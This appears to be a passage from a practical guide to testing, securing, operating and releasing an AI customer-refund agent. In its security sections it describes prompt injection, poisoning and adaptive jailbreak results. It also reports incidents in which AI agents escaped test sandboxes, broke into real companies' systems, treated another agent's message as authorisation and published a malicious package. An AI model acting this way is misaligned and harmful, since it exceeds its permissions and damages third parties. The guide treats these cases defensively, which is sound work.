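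A failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) rates how often each fault occurs, which works for outages. Past frequency is a poor guide to attacks, because attackers can switch to a weakness as soon as they find it. A team can instead rank threats by the damage they could do, the access they require and how easily someone could repeat them.

| Threat | What the attacker needs | Worst result | Test |
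|---|---|---|---|
| Customer falsely claims that a manager approved a refund | An order | Loss of up to $500 per customer | Testers try to get refunds the policy forbids |
| Photo contains text requesting other people's orders | An order | Data leak, unless the lookup tool returns only the sender's orders | Add made-up customers and search replies for their details |
| Customer's first email leaves a false "identity verified" note in memory | Two emails | Agent skips later identity checks | Testers write twice, a few days apart |
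| Altered package runs inside the harness | Control of a supplier's account | Stolen payment key, which bypasses the policy gate | Offer the build system a harmless altered package |
| Thief uses a developer's laptop | One careless download | Higher refund limit or altered policy | Try both changes from an ordinary staff account |

False claims are the easiest attack to try, but an altered package or a stolen laptop could do more damage because it bypasses the gate.

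The shop then gives testers a goal, such as a refund on an expired order, and a fixed number of attempts. The testers should know the system prompt and the gate's rules, since a patient attacker could work out much of both. For each goal, the team records whether anyone reached it and how many attempts it took.

Repairs should go outside the model where possible. A new sentence in the prompt may stop only one wording of a false claim, while the approval check planned in the FMEA stops the claim however it is worded. The successful attack becomes a regression test, and the testers then attack the repaired system again.

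### Text that the model takes for an instruction

In prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that an AI agent reads as part of its work, and the agent follows them. The Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), an international statement of AI safety research priorities, lists defences against prompt injection among its priorities for AI agents.

Databases had a similar problem when text typed into a web form could run as a command. Programmers largely solved it by sending commands and data separately. A language model receives both as one sequence of text, so it has to infer which parts to obey and can get this wrong.

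OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a case of misplaced trust that involved no outside attacker. During a security test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents were breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. One agent paused because the next step seemed unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" on a message board the agents shared, with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the second agent had no authority to give it.

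Poisoning means corrupting data that an AI system will rely on later. The failure may happen long after the attack, which makes the cause harder to find. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which attackers poisoned the documents an agent retrieves, and others in which attackers planted false memories in an agent just by sending it queries. Pan and colleagues recommend recording the source and authority of each item an agent stores. At the shop, a note that began as a customer's claim should stay labelled as a claim, and the gate should accept proof of identity only from the code that checks it.

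Attackers can also poison a model's training data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that about 250 documents were enough to plant a hidden behaviour in any of the models tested, which had 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest model needed no more documents than the smallest, although it trained on over 20 times as much clean data. The models only learned to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, so the result doesn't show that more harmful behaviour would be as easy to plant.

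### How often attacks succeed

Attack success rates depend heavily on whether the attacker can adapt. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes a public competition to attack 22 agents in 44 realistic scenarios. Participants could read the agents' replies and try again. They made 1.8 million attempts, and just over 60,000 (about 3%) got an agent to break its rules. That average understates the risk, because on a benchmark built from the attacks, nearly all agents broke most of the rules tested within 10 to 100 attempts. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to attack.

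Defences can look much stronger than they are when they are tested only against fixed attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts to make a model ignore its safety rules). The developers of most of these defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded. When Nasr and colleagues adapted their attacks to each defence, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

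Those researchers had more skill and computing power than most people who would try to trick the shop out of a kettle, and newer models resist attacks better. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that an adaptive attacker succeeded about 1% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5 working in a web browser, and still called the risk meaningful. If a supplier offers the shop a filter for injected instructions, the shop should ask whether the testers knew how the filter worked and could change their attacks. Either way, the shop should assume that some attacks will get past the model, and rely on the policy gate and restricted permissions to limit the loss.

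### Models, packages and tools from outside

An attacker who can't fool the agent may be able to alter something it is built from. So the shop needs an inventory of the agent's components and their provenance, meaning where each came from and who has changed it since. A fingerprint, a short code computed from a file's contents, shows whether the file has changed.

| Component | What the inventory records | Check before use |
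|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | Provider and exact version | Ask how the provider protects its training data; repeat the attack tests for each version |
| Policy documents and test cases | Author, approver and date | Fingerprint matches the approved copy |
| Software packages | Name, version, source and fingerprint | Install only listed versions; verify the publisher's signature |
| Tool servers | Owner, address and tool descriptions | Compare the descriptions with the approved copy |

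Tool descriptions need checking because the harness puts them in the model's context, where an altered description could act as an injected instruction.

A digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of a particular key and hasn't changed since. An unsafe file can still have a valid signature, and once someone steals the key, a signature no longer shows who signed the file. In the July incident, OpenAI's agents obtained the signing key of an internal package service and used it to forge administrator credentials.

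A package's name is weak evidence that the package is safe to install. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model found setup instructions naming a package that didn't exist, then published a malicious package under that name on PyPI, the main public source of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. One belonged to a security company that scans new packages, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. An installer that accepted only versions and fingerprints from an approved list would have rejected the package.

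The Secure Software Development Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers ordinary practices such as reviewing code, protecting source code and fixing vulnerabilities. Its profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A (2024), extends these to models and their data. The profile advises developers to protect model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training data from unauthorised changes. It also advises them to check data for signs of poisoning or tampering before using it for training or testing, and to track its provenance when known. The profile is also for companies that build on or buy someone else's model, so the shop can use it as a list of questions for its provider.

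The profile builds on version 1.1 of the framework. NIST published a draft of version 1.2 in December 2025, so a contract that requires compliance should specify the version. Practice is less settled for agents that load tools from many sources. Bengio and colleagues describe agent supply chains as an area of ongoing research.

### How much was new in the Binance theft

In October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, partly by using one of its own AI tools. According to *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft* (Greig, 2026), the attack began in June, when an engineer trying to install a popular AI coding tool downloaded malicious software. Binance detected it and replaced the computer, but the hackers had already learned about the engineer's colleagues. In September, they approached another engineer with a fake job offer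 and sent a coding assignment containing malware, which Binance's security software missed.

*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) reports that on October 20 the hackers used the AI tool and the second engineer's computer to take control of two wallet developers' systems. Nine days later, they used stolen credentials to run a malicious script against the service that signs withdrawals. Binance's *Security Incident Update*, issued the next day, reported no evidence that any wallet's private key had leaked. The hackers apparently didn't need the keys, because they could submit withdrawals to the signing service.

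Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, argues in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the new element in the hack was Binance's AI, not the attacker's. He said none of the other steps required an AI model. They included a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to deploy software.

The published sequence mostly supports Segal. Greig and Constantin don't explain how the hackers controlled the AI tool, so it's unclear whether they used prompt injection or gave it orders from a trusted computer. If they gave it orders from a trusted computer, any automation program with the same access might have worked just as well. But an AI tool makes access harder to judge, because it accepts free-form requests and can combine its permissions in ways nobody considered when granting them.

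The clearest weaknesses were ordinary. The first transactions moved almost $400 million, and later ones moved $1.4 billion in bitcoin after Binance had begun investigating. A limit on total withdrawals that couldn't be changed with the stolen credentials might have stopped the later transfers. Binance also lost time because it had to work out during the attack how to revoke access.

The shop can run the equivalent test by giving a tester a developer's ordinary account and any internal AI assistants that come with it. The tester then tries to raise the $200 limit, edit the returns policy or reach the payment key.

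### Isolating the test environment

Attack tests can cause damage, because they encourage unusual behaviour and often run with safeguards off. In July 2026, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its security tests and found three incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets in an outside partner's test environment. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave it to them. In the most serious incident, a model reached a database with several hundred rows of a company's data. Anthropic later found a fourth incident, from January.

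OpenAI's environment had no open internet connection, but agents could install software through an internal package service that did. By May 26, one agent had found a way to send internet requests through the service. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May, but the leaders who handled an outage of the service in July didn't know the activity's significance. They had the service rebuilt and restarted the tests, and the agents soon reached the internet again. By July 11, they were running commands on Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI stopped the tests after a security alert on July 19, which came 54 days after the first unintended internet access.

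Reuters reported that Anthropic paused external security tests of unreleased models for "several weeks". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the EU could open investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as December.

Anthropic at first described its incidents as closer to operational failures than to model misalignment, but revised that judgement after further experiments. Claude Mythos 5, which had published the malicious package, repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran the model from points in the original record with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model still took offensive actions and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of a misconfigured test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for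 the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. These simulations did not include an outside attacker adapting to the models. Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented all four incidents.

A test environment should therefore block every outside connection except those on a short list. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) permits only a connection to the model by default, with the access keys stored outside the environment. The refund agent also needs the payment provider's test service and an internal mailbox. OpenAI's experience shows that the team must check what each permitted service can itself connect to. Before every run, a script should try to contact a forbidden address, send an outside email and make a live payment. The run should start only if all three attempts fail.

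Agents may look outside the permitted area when a task can't be solved, so Anthropic now asks testers to confirm that each task is solvable. In the test behind the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board during the incident. Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claim that there is no internet, which may be false.

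The stop procedure needs an automatic trigger and a person with authority to act. Anthropic's rules call for a monitor that ends a run and alerts someone when the model goes outside its permitted scope. But one monitor Anthropic tested afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it treated the targets as simulated based on the model's written reasoning. The shop's trigger should therefore depend on network and payment records, which the model's explanations can't change.

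After the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The refund tests are easy to repeat, so the shop can stop them first and investigate afterwards. Any contact with an unlisted address should end the run and disable the run's keys, and a named person should approve the restart only after finding out how the agent got through.

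## Preparing to operate the service

Once real customers write to the refund agent, someone has to notice its failures, repair the damage and decide when to switch it off. Service management covers this work. The shop has to arrange most of it before launch, so that staff don't have to look for the payment provider's phone number during an outage.

### What to arrange before launch

A company can adopt ITIL in whole or in part. ILX Group (2026) dates the launch of Version 5 to January 2026. Much of its advice on daily operations hasn't changed yet. According to ITSM.tools' *ITIL (Version 5) Explained*, the management practices carry over from ITIL 4, with updated guides planned for the second half of 2026.

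ISO/IEC 20000-1 is a standard, so an auditor can check a company against it. ISO (2018) lists the third edition as current, having confirmed it in 2023 and amended it in 2024. According to the *SC 40 Business Plan 2025* (ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 40, 2025), the responsible committee is already revising the series, so a contract that cites the standard should name the edition.

The contents list in iTeh Standards' *Information technology — Service management — Part 1* includes roles, suppliers, capacity, incidents, problems and continuity. A shop with one agent probably doesn't need certification, but it can use those headings as a checklist:

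| Arrangement | At the shop |
|---|---|
| Owner | Customer service manager answers for the release standard and can stop automatic refunds |
| Support path | Customer, then support staff, then the developer on call, then the supplier |
| Incident and problem management | One log of what went wrong, and another of causes nobody has removed yet |
| Capacity plan | Staff hours as well as computing: each extra 1% of requests sent to staff takes 50 hours a month |
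| Supplier agreements | Notice before a model version retires, usage limits, and a contact for wrong answers as well as outages |
| Continuity plan | What happens to requests if the model is down for an hour, a day or a week |

The support path needs rules for escalating cases. Emory University's *IT Service Management Glossary* distinguishes functional escalation, which sends a case to people with more expertise, from hierarchical escalation, which brings in management because the case is serious or is taking too long. A duplicate refund needs functional escalation, but if the agent starts paying every claim it receives, the shop needs both kinds at once.

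According to guidance on the standard from EVS (2023), the Estonian standards body, a company can't show conformity if other parties run its entire service, but it normally can if they run only parts. The shop can use outside providers for its model, payments and email, but it still needs its own owner for the whole service.

### Restoring service and removing the cause

ITIL separates incident management, which restores the service, from problem management, which finds and removes the cause. People often confuse the two during an outage. According to Global Knowledge, ITIL 4 defines an incident as an unplanned interruption to a service or a drop in its quality, and a problem as a cause, or potential cause, of one or more incidents.

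Suppose the agent begins refusing valid refunds because last year's returns policy is back in the document store. The incident team sends all refusals to staff, which protects customers within minutes even if nobody yet knows the cause. The problem stays open after the refusals stop, until someone finds out how the old policy got there and prevents it from happening again. Otherwise, the policy may return with the next backup.

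OpenAI did only the first job in July 2026, when it rebuilt its package service after an outage. With a shared list of open problems, the people in charge might have learned what another team had noticed in May.

### Planning for the supplier's outages

*An Empirical Characterization of Outages and Incidents in Public Services for Large Language Models* (Chu, Talluri and colleagues, 2025) uses public status reports up to August 2024 from eight services run by OpenAI, Anthropic and Character.AI. The median incident took about an hour to resolve, and most ended within three hours, but 6–8% lasted more than a day. For chatbots and the main APIs, which other companies' software connects to, the median gap between incidents was about two days.

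The shop therefore needs a plan for a long outage. A full day without the model would leave 667 requests waiting. Staff would need 167 hours to answer them by hand at 15 minutes each, so the plan has to specify which requests they handle first and what the shop tells everyone else.

A provider's published availability may differ from what an individual customer experiences, so the shop should measure the availability it gets. Chu and colleagues report a mean of 99.82% for OpenAI's API, using OpenAI's convention that a minute of partial outage counts as 0.3 of a minute. If those minutes counted in full, as they would for an affected customer, the same records would give about 99.6%. OpenAI's *Errors on API Endpoints* (2025) also warns that its availability figures combine all customers, models and error types, and that an individual customer's may differ.

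Chu and colleagues saw no correlation between different providers' outages and suggest using one provider as a backup for another. Their data support this for the OpenAI and Anthropic APIs. OpenAI's API had an outage on only 1 of the 25 days when Anthropic's did, which is no more than chance would produce. The chatbots' outages look less independent, since ChatGPT had an outage on 7 of Claude's 29 outage days (24%), compared with 11% of days overall. These numbers are small, and both companies have changed a great deal since 2024.

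The shop will also have to do much of its own diagnosis, because only 6.15% of the incident reports included a postmortem, an account of what went wrong and why. If the shop needs to know what caused an outage, it should ask for postmortems in the contract.

### Service level objectives and error budgets

A service level objective (SLO) is a numerical target for how often a service must behave acceptably over a period. The error budget is the number of failures that the target permits. If the shop turns its limit of 2% wrong outcomes into a monthly SLO of 98%, the budget is:

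20,000 × (1 − 0.98) = 400 failures

That is about 13 a day. If the team finds 100 wrong outcomes in the first three days, the agent is using the budget two and a half times too fast and will exhaust it on day 12. The team should decide in advance what it will do when the budget runs out. It might postpone new features, work only on reliability, and send the kinds of request that fail most often to staff.

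The agent's true failure rate needs to be below 2%. At exactly 2%, it will exceed 400 failures by chance in about half of all months. To stay within the budget in 95% of months, it needs a true rate of about 1.8%, even if failures are independent.

The service needs more than one error budget. The limit on bad refunds has its own budget of 10 in a month with 10,000 refunds. Delay needs a separate target because a correct reply that arrives four hours late doesn't count as a wrong outcome. That target has to allow for supplier outages. An SLO of 99.5% of replies within an hour would permit 100 late replies a month, and about 100 requests a month arrive while the model is unavailable, so outages alone could use up the whole allowance.

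Such events may use little of the main budget. For example, Anthropic's *Elevated errors across many models* (2026) describes an incident on June 16 in which about 10% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8 failed for nearly two hours. The refund agent would have received about 55 emails in that time. If each case needs three model calls and the harness never retries, about 15 cases would have hit an error, using 4% of the month's budget. If the harness tried each call up to three times and the errors were unrelated, probably no cases would have failed.

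Anthropic announced a fix after 37 minutes, then reported 15 minutes later that errors were continuing. The shop should therefore try a few waiting cases before releasing the whole queue.

### Why monitoring misses fluent wrong answers

An ordinary uptime monitor sends a request and checks that a reply comes back promptly without an error code. An agent that applies last year's policy passes this check every time, because its refusals are prompt and correctly formatted. If a fault caused 3% of requests to be wrongly refused, it would produce 600 wrong outcomes a month, far more than the June outage, while the monitor showed 100% uptime.

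*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) covers Microsoft's incident records from June 2020 to February 2024. In 14.5% of the high-severity incidents examined, the service returned bad output without an error, or a content filter made the wrong decision. People rather than monitors reported 38.3% of the wider set of generative AI incidents, compared with 13.7% of incidents in other cloud services. Immature products may explain part of that gap, since 45.9% of the AI services were still in development or preview.

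More sensitive alarms would not fully solve the problem, because the monitors' false alarm rate was already 11.0% for the AI services, against 3.8% for the other services. One monitor in the study raised an alert when more than 4% of calls failed within an hour. At the shop's 28 requests an hour, two failures would trigger it. If the agent exactly met its 98% target and the monitor detected every failure, the alarm would still go off two or three times a day.

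The shop needs other signals that tend to change when answers are wrong:

| Signal | What it can reveal | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Emails that match no payment, or payments that match no approved case | False confirmations, duplicate refunds | Misses a wrong decision that the harness carried out correctly |
| Fixed test cases, run every hour | A changed model, prompt or policy | Covers only cases that someone thought to write |
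| Customers who write again about the same order | Wrong refusals, confusing replies | Overpaid customers may stay silent |
| Share of the agent's proposals that staff reverse | A misread policy | Hurried staff may approve everything |
| Shares of requests refunded, refused and handed over | Drift | A new product or a holiday also changes them |
| Staff review of random closed cases | Any kind of wrong outcome | Slow and imprecise |

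Drift is a change after launch in the inputs a system receives or in the correct answers to those inputs. Pan and colleagues recommend monitoring inputs and outputs separately. For example, if customers start asking about a new product and errors rise, the agent may need new instructions. If errors rise while the requests look the same, the team should look for a change in the model, the documents or a tool.

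Drift may not show up in a single day's figures. Suppose the agent normally refunds half of all requests, and a fault makes it wrongly refuse 3% of all requests. The refund share falls from 50% to 47%. With 667 requests a day, the share typically varies by about 2 percentage points by chance, so the drop is hard to notice in one day's figure. Over a week, the chance variation is only about 0.7 points, and the drop is clear. By then the agent has wrongly refused about 140 customers. A test case about the affected policy could have caught the fault within an hour.

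Only the random review estimates the SLO directly, and its estimate is rough. If staff check 500 closed cases a month at three minutes each, the review takes 25 hours. If they find 10 wrong outcomes, the best estimate is 400 wrong outcomes for the month, with a 95% confidence interval of about 190 to 730. From that sample, the shop can tell that the agent fails less than 5% of the time, but not whether the month's failures stayed within the error budget.

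### What incident records contain

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in a Microsoft service that runs AI models for customers. They assigned each incident one main cause:

| Cause | Incidents | Share | Typical example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference engine (the program that runs the model) | 94 | 60% | A long request times out |
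| Infrastructure | 31 | 20% | A faulty machine |
| Model configuration | 25 | 16% | A missing or wrong message header |
| Operations | 6 | 4% | A faulty rollout |

Automatic monitoring detected 115 of the incidents (74%) before customers reported them. Engineers needed a hotfix, an urgent change to code or settings, for 44 (28%). In another 75 (48%), they only watched, often because the fault cleared by itself. The remaining cases mostly needed more capacity, a restart or rerouted traffic.

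These results support the shop's existing retries and queue, because those work best against timeouts and overload. They also suggest that the developer on call shouldn't rewrite the prompt at the first burst of errors. Some incidents lasted much longer, though. In April, a quarter of incidents took more than about 32 hours to mitigate, and in May a quarter took more than 49.

The 74% detection rate isn't good evidence that wrong answers get detected. Ranganathan and colleagues list an error code for all 156 incidents, so failures that looked like successes hardly appear in the data. The rate also leaves out incidents that nobody ever noticed. Nor is it evidence of progress from the 62% that monitors detected in the earlier Microsoft study, because that study covered different services and included less severe incidents.

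### Counting failures against use

Comparisons over time also require dividing counts by use, or exposure. Suppose the shop finds 380 wrong outcomes in a month with 20,000 requests and 300 in a month with 14,000. The count fell by a fifth, but the failure rate rose from 1.9% to 2.1%.

Published outage counts often don't account for how much a service is used. ICTbusiness' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* (2026) reports that days of heavy disruption at four AI apps rose from 6 in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 a year later. A day counted if user complaints exceeded ten times the service's median. If that median covers the whole period, a fast-growing service would cross the threshold more easily in later months, even if the same share of requests failed. The services may well have become less reliable, but the count alone doesn't show that they did.

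Exposure isn't enough to establish a trend either, as Pan and colleagues found when they reanalysed 479 disengagements by self-driving cars in California, the records behind the Waymo and Zoox comparison earlier. For each company, they modelled the expected number in month *t* as:

miles driven × exp(α + βt)

A negative β means disengagements per mile are falling. For Waymo, β was −0.021, a drop of about 2% each month. The Poisson model, which is the usual one for counts, assumes that events happen independently at the expected rate. It gave a standard error of 0.011, which seemed to give weak evidence of a real decline.

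But Waymo's monthly counts varied about twice as much as that model allows. This overdispersion can arise when failures cluster, for instance because of a difficult route or a bad software version. Allowing for the extra variation raised the standard error to 0.016. The data were then consistent with anything from a 5% monthly fall to a 1% monthly rise, so Pan and colleagues conclude that it was more honest to keep monitoring than to report progress. The declines at Cruise and Pony AI remained after the same correction, and Zoox's rate was flat.

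The refund agent's failures will cluster too, because one bad policy page can cause dozens. Suppose the shop could count every wrong outcome and found 400 in one month and 340 in the next, with 20,000 requests in each. If the failures were independent, chance would typically produce a difference of about 27, so a fall of 60 would be fairly good evidence of improvement. If the variance of the counts is twice what independence implies, the typical difference is about 38, and the fall could plausibly be luck. Recording the model, prompt and policy version with each failure helps the team see which failures share a cause.

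### The readiness review

In a readiness review, someone who didn't build the system checks whether the shop can run it. The reviewer should ask for demonstrations as well as documents. For example, a document may state that the customer service manager can stop automatic refunds, but when the reviewer asks her to do it in the test environment, she may find that only one developer has the password.

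The reviewer triggers each alert and checks who receives it, whether that person has written instructions, and who covers for them at night. In Chen and colleagues' incident study, engineers resolved incidents faster when they had a troubleshooting guide, though this may be partly because easier incidents are more likely to have one. The reviewer then picks a random case and asks support staff to reconstruct it from the log. The reviewer also restores the action ledger from a backup and looks up how to reach each supplier on a Sunday.

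The review should produce a list of gaps, each with an owner and a due date. The shop has to close some gaps before launch, such as a stop switch that nobody on duty can use, but others can wait, such as a dashboard that takes a minute to load.

### A practice incident

A practice incident tests whether people can use these arrangements together, which a review of each one separately cannot show. The shop could run one in a copy of the system with simulated customers. The organiser replaces the current 60-day returns policy with last year's 30-day policy and tells only the service's owner. If a tenth of requests concern items delivered between 30 and 60 days ago, the agent will wrongly refuse about three customers an hour, and every uptime chart will look normal.

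The organiser records when each step happens:

1. *Detection.* An hourly test case about a 45-day-old order should fail first. If it doesn't exist, the team has to wait for complaints, and support staff may treat each as a separate grievance. A two-day delay would mean about 133 wrong refusals, a third of the month's error budget.
2. *Containment.* Someone sends all refusals to staff. This step reveals whether the person on call has the authority to do it, and whether staff can cope. If half of all requests end in refusal, they will receive 14 cases an hour, enough work for three or four people.
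3. *Repair.* The team uses the policy version in the log to find every customer it wrongly refused, then pays and writes to them. If the log doesn't contain the version, someone has to reread every refusal.
4. *Removing the cause.* The team opens a problem record and finds out why the document's expiry date didn't keep it out of the search.

Finding the cause of an outage can take most of the time needed to resolve it. Chu and colleagues describe a ChatGPT outage in April 2024 in which OpenAI spent 2.7 of the 3 hours identifying the fault and ten minutes fixing it. That was longer than usual, but the example supports containing the damage before anyone knows the cause.

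A second exercise could simulate ten minutes of timeouts from the model provider. The right response is to let the queue hold the requests and do almost nothing else. The organiser should watch for people who restart services, change settings or issue refunds outside the action ledger.

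## Deciding whether to release

The shop now has test results, a list of gaps from the readiness review and probably a launch date, but someone still has to decide whether to release the agent. Richard and colleagues separate testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system, which a busy team can easily merge. Testing produces data about how the system behaves under stated conditions, and evaluation means judging that data against criteria. An authority, typically outside the test organisation, then decides whether to field the system by weighing that judgement alongside operational need, cost and schedule.

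### Who decides

Every release needs a risk owner, the person accountable for the losses if the decision is wrong. At the shop, the customer service manager is already responsible for the release standard, so she owns the risk and approves the release. The heads of finance and security can each veto it. The developers present the evidence but don't vote, and neither does the project manager, who is responsible for the launch date.

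The people who approve a release shouldn't also be responsible for meeting the launch date, because test results often need interpretation. Suppose the test permits 12 wrong outcomes, and the agent has 12 plus a refusal that two experienced staff disagree about. A manager whose bonus depends on launching on Monday has a reason to call that refusal correct. The consequences of delay are a legitimate concern, but the owner should consider them only after deciding what the evidence supports.

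People with a veto may block a launch indefinitely if they are held responsible for losses but gain nothing from launching. Anyone who vetoes a launch should therefore state which part of the standard lacks support and what evidence would change the decision.

OpenAI has published safety guidelines for training its most advanced models. According to a Chinese news report, 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a separate team member writes a dissent that looks for flaws in the safety argument, and the training team has to respond. The senior reviewers include a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can stop the run. These guidelines cover training runs, not product releases, and OpenAI is still putting them into practice. The shop could still adopt the written dissent with little effort.

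The model provider's approval of its own model can't replace the shop's decision, because the provider has never tested the model on the shop's returns policy. Bengio and colleagues describe responsibility for agents as spread across developers, deployers, cloud platforms and open-source projects, and conclude that none of them can ensure reliability alone.

Sometimes the owner will accept a gap, for example if the team hasn't yet rehearsed a week-long outage of the model. The exception should record the reason, a named owner, any temporary protection and an expiry date. If the agent keeps running after that date until someone objects, the exception is permanent in practice. Switching off automatic refunds unless the owner renews the exception makes someone look at the gap again.

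### What the management frameworks contribute

COBIT, from the professional association ISACA, is a framework for governing a company's technology. Its 2019 edition separates governance from management. A board governs by evaluating options, setting direction and monitoring results, while management plans, builds and runs the systems. COBIT also assigns responsibility and accountability for each practice. It would help the shop decide who can raise the $200 limit.

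ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, roles and routines an organisation uses to manage its AI. It requires a risk assessment, an assessment of possible effects on people, internal audits and management reviews. An outside auditor can certify that an organisation meets the standard.

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023, is voluntary. Pan and colleagues summarise its four functions as "govern" (accountability and change control), "map" (understanding the context), "measure" (testing and monitoring) and "manage" (reducing risks and improving the system).

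A company could follow all three frameworks and still not know how often its agent pays the wrong amount. Two shops with ISO/IEC 42001 certificates could run agents with error rates of 0.5% and 5%. The frameworks help a company decide who should measure the failure rate and who should act on it, but the company still has to measure it on the exact configuration it will deploy.

NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft method for designing those measurements. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. Pan and colleagues describe four stages, in which an organisation states its objectives, builds an evaluation for its own context, applies the measurements and then questions the resulting evidence. The evaluation consists of "Events" and "Tools", which produce data on "Blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

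At the shop, one Block might be "pays the right amount once", and its Events could include replayed customer requests, the experiment with out-of-date payment records, and an attack exercise. A team that started from this objective would soon see that a general customer-service benchmark provides little data on it.

The draft may still change, since NIST took comments until October 6, 2026. NIST also acknowledges in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* that consistent practices for valid and reproducible AI evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

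### Writing a reliability case

A reliability case is a written argument, with evidence, that a system meets its release standard within its operating envelope. Richard and colleagues divide such a case into claims, evidence and the argument that connects them. They worry most about teams that have claims and evidence but never examine the argument. In its argument, the shop has to explain why results on past emails should hold for next month's customers.

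Pan and colleagues fill in a case for the Californian self-driving records, covering the intended function, envelope, definition of failure, metrics, data, monitoring and limits. Under limits, they warn against combining disengagements with collisions, which are rarer and more severe. They advise engineers to write such a case before giving a system more autonomy.

The team can add a section to its case for release that lists counter-evidence, which is any result that weakens the claim. The section should include failures the team has since repaired, because they show where the design was weak. Someone other than the author of the case should write this section.

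The case also needs to list the events that make it expire, including every change that already requires retesting. An expiry date is useful too, because the agent's saved notes keep changing. Richard and colleagues therefore treat the decision to deploy an agent as ongoing.

### The refund agent's case

The shop's case could fit on one page:

| Part | Refund agent, first release |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 2% of requests end in a wrong outcome. At most 1 in 1,000 refunds is unauthorised or of the wrong amount. |
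| Envelope | Emailed requests from customers with an order on record; refunds up to $200; one version of the model and harness; the current returns policy |
| Evidence | After the last repair, the agent handled 1,000 new requests with 11 wrong outcomes. It made 500 refunds, none of them bad. |
| Counter-evidence | Out-of-date payment records led to 50 duplicate refunds in the first fault test, and to none after the repair. Six of the 11 wrong outcomes involved orders with two items. |
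| Remaining doubt | 500 refunds are too few for the second limit. Customers may write differently once they know that software is answering. |
| Expires | When the model, prompt, harness, policy or payment interface changes; when the agent uses up an error budget; or after three months |
| Owner | Customer service manager |

The shop has enough data to support the first limit. It found 11 wrong outcomes in 1,000 requests, so it can claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1.8%.

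The tests don't show that the agent meets the second limit, which is a bad refund rate of 0.1%. A run of 500 refunds without a bad one rules out only rates above about 0.6%. At 10,000 refunds a month, a result like this is consistent with 60 bad refunds, and the limit allows 10. Saying "we found no bad refunds in testing" would therefore be true but misleading. The shop needs nearly 2,500 more refunds without a bad one, by the calculation used earlier for sample sizes.

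The owner can release the agent as planned or choose one of three alternatives. Suppose checking a test request or approving a refund takes three minutes, and 40% of refunds are for $50 or less:

| Option | Staff time | Bad refunds the test can't rule out | Largest monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release as planned | None | 60 a month | $12,000 |
| Delay and test 5,000 more requests | 250 hours, plus answering all requests by hand | None while waiting | None |
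| Pay up to $50 automatically; staff approve the rest | 300 hours a month | 60 a month | $3,000 |
| Staff approve every refund | 500 hours a month | 10 a month, if staff catch five in six | $2,000 |

Delay gives the cleanest evidence, but staff would have to keep answering every request themselves, which takes 167 hours a day.

Narrower permissions reduce the loss, but the shop would still have no evidence that the agent meets the limit of 1 in 1,000. The test doesn't show which refunds are risky, so all 60 bad ones could be small.

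Human approval is the best choice here. It takes about 17 hours of staff time a day, far less than answering every request by hand. In about eight days, the agent would propose the 2,500 refunds the shop needs. Pan and colleagues similarly recommend limiting early use to tasks that a person confirms, and restricting irreversible actions until the controls have worked in the field.

The new evidence is reliable only if reviewers catch bad refunds, since any they approve will be counted as good. The shop can measure how many they miss by mixing in some refunds it knows are bad and blocking those payments. If reviewers miss one in five, the shop needs about a quarter more refunds to support the same limit. If the system itself proposes even one bad refund, 3,000 refunds would no longer be enough, and the shop would have to keep the approval step.

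The second limit may be too strict, since the extra loss is at most $10,000 a month and staff time costs more. If the owner thinks so, she should change the standard openly, with written reasons and the agreement of the people who hold vetoes. If she just waives the limit, the team will learn to expect a waiver whenever the agent fails to meet one.

### A release that OpenAI cancelled

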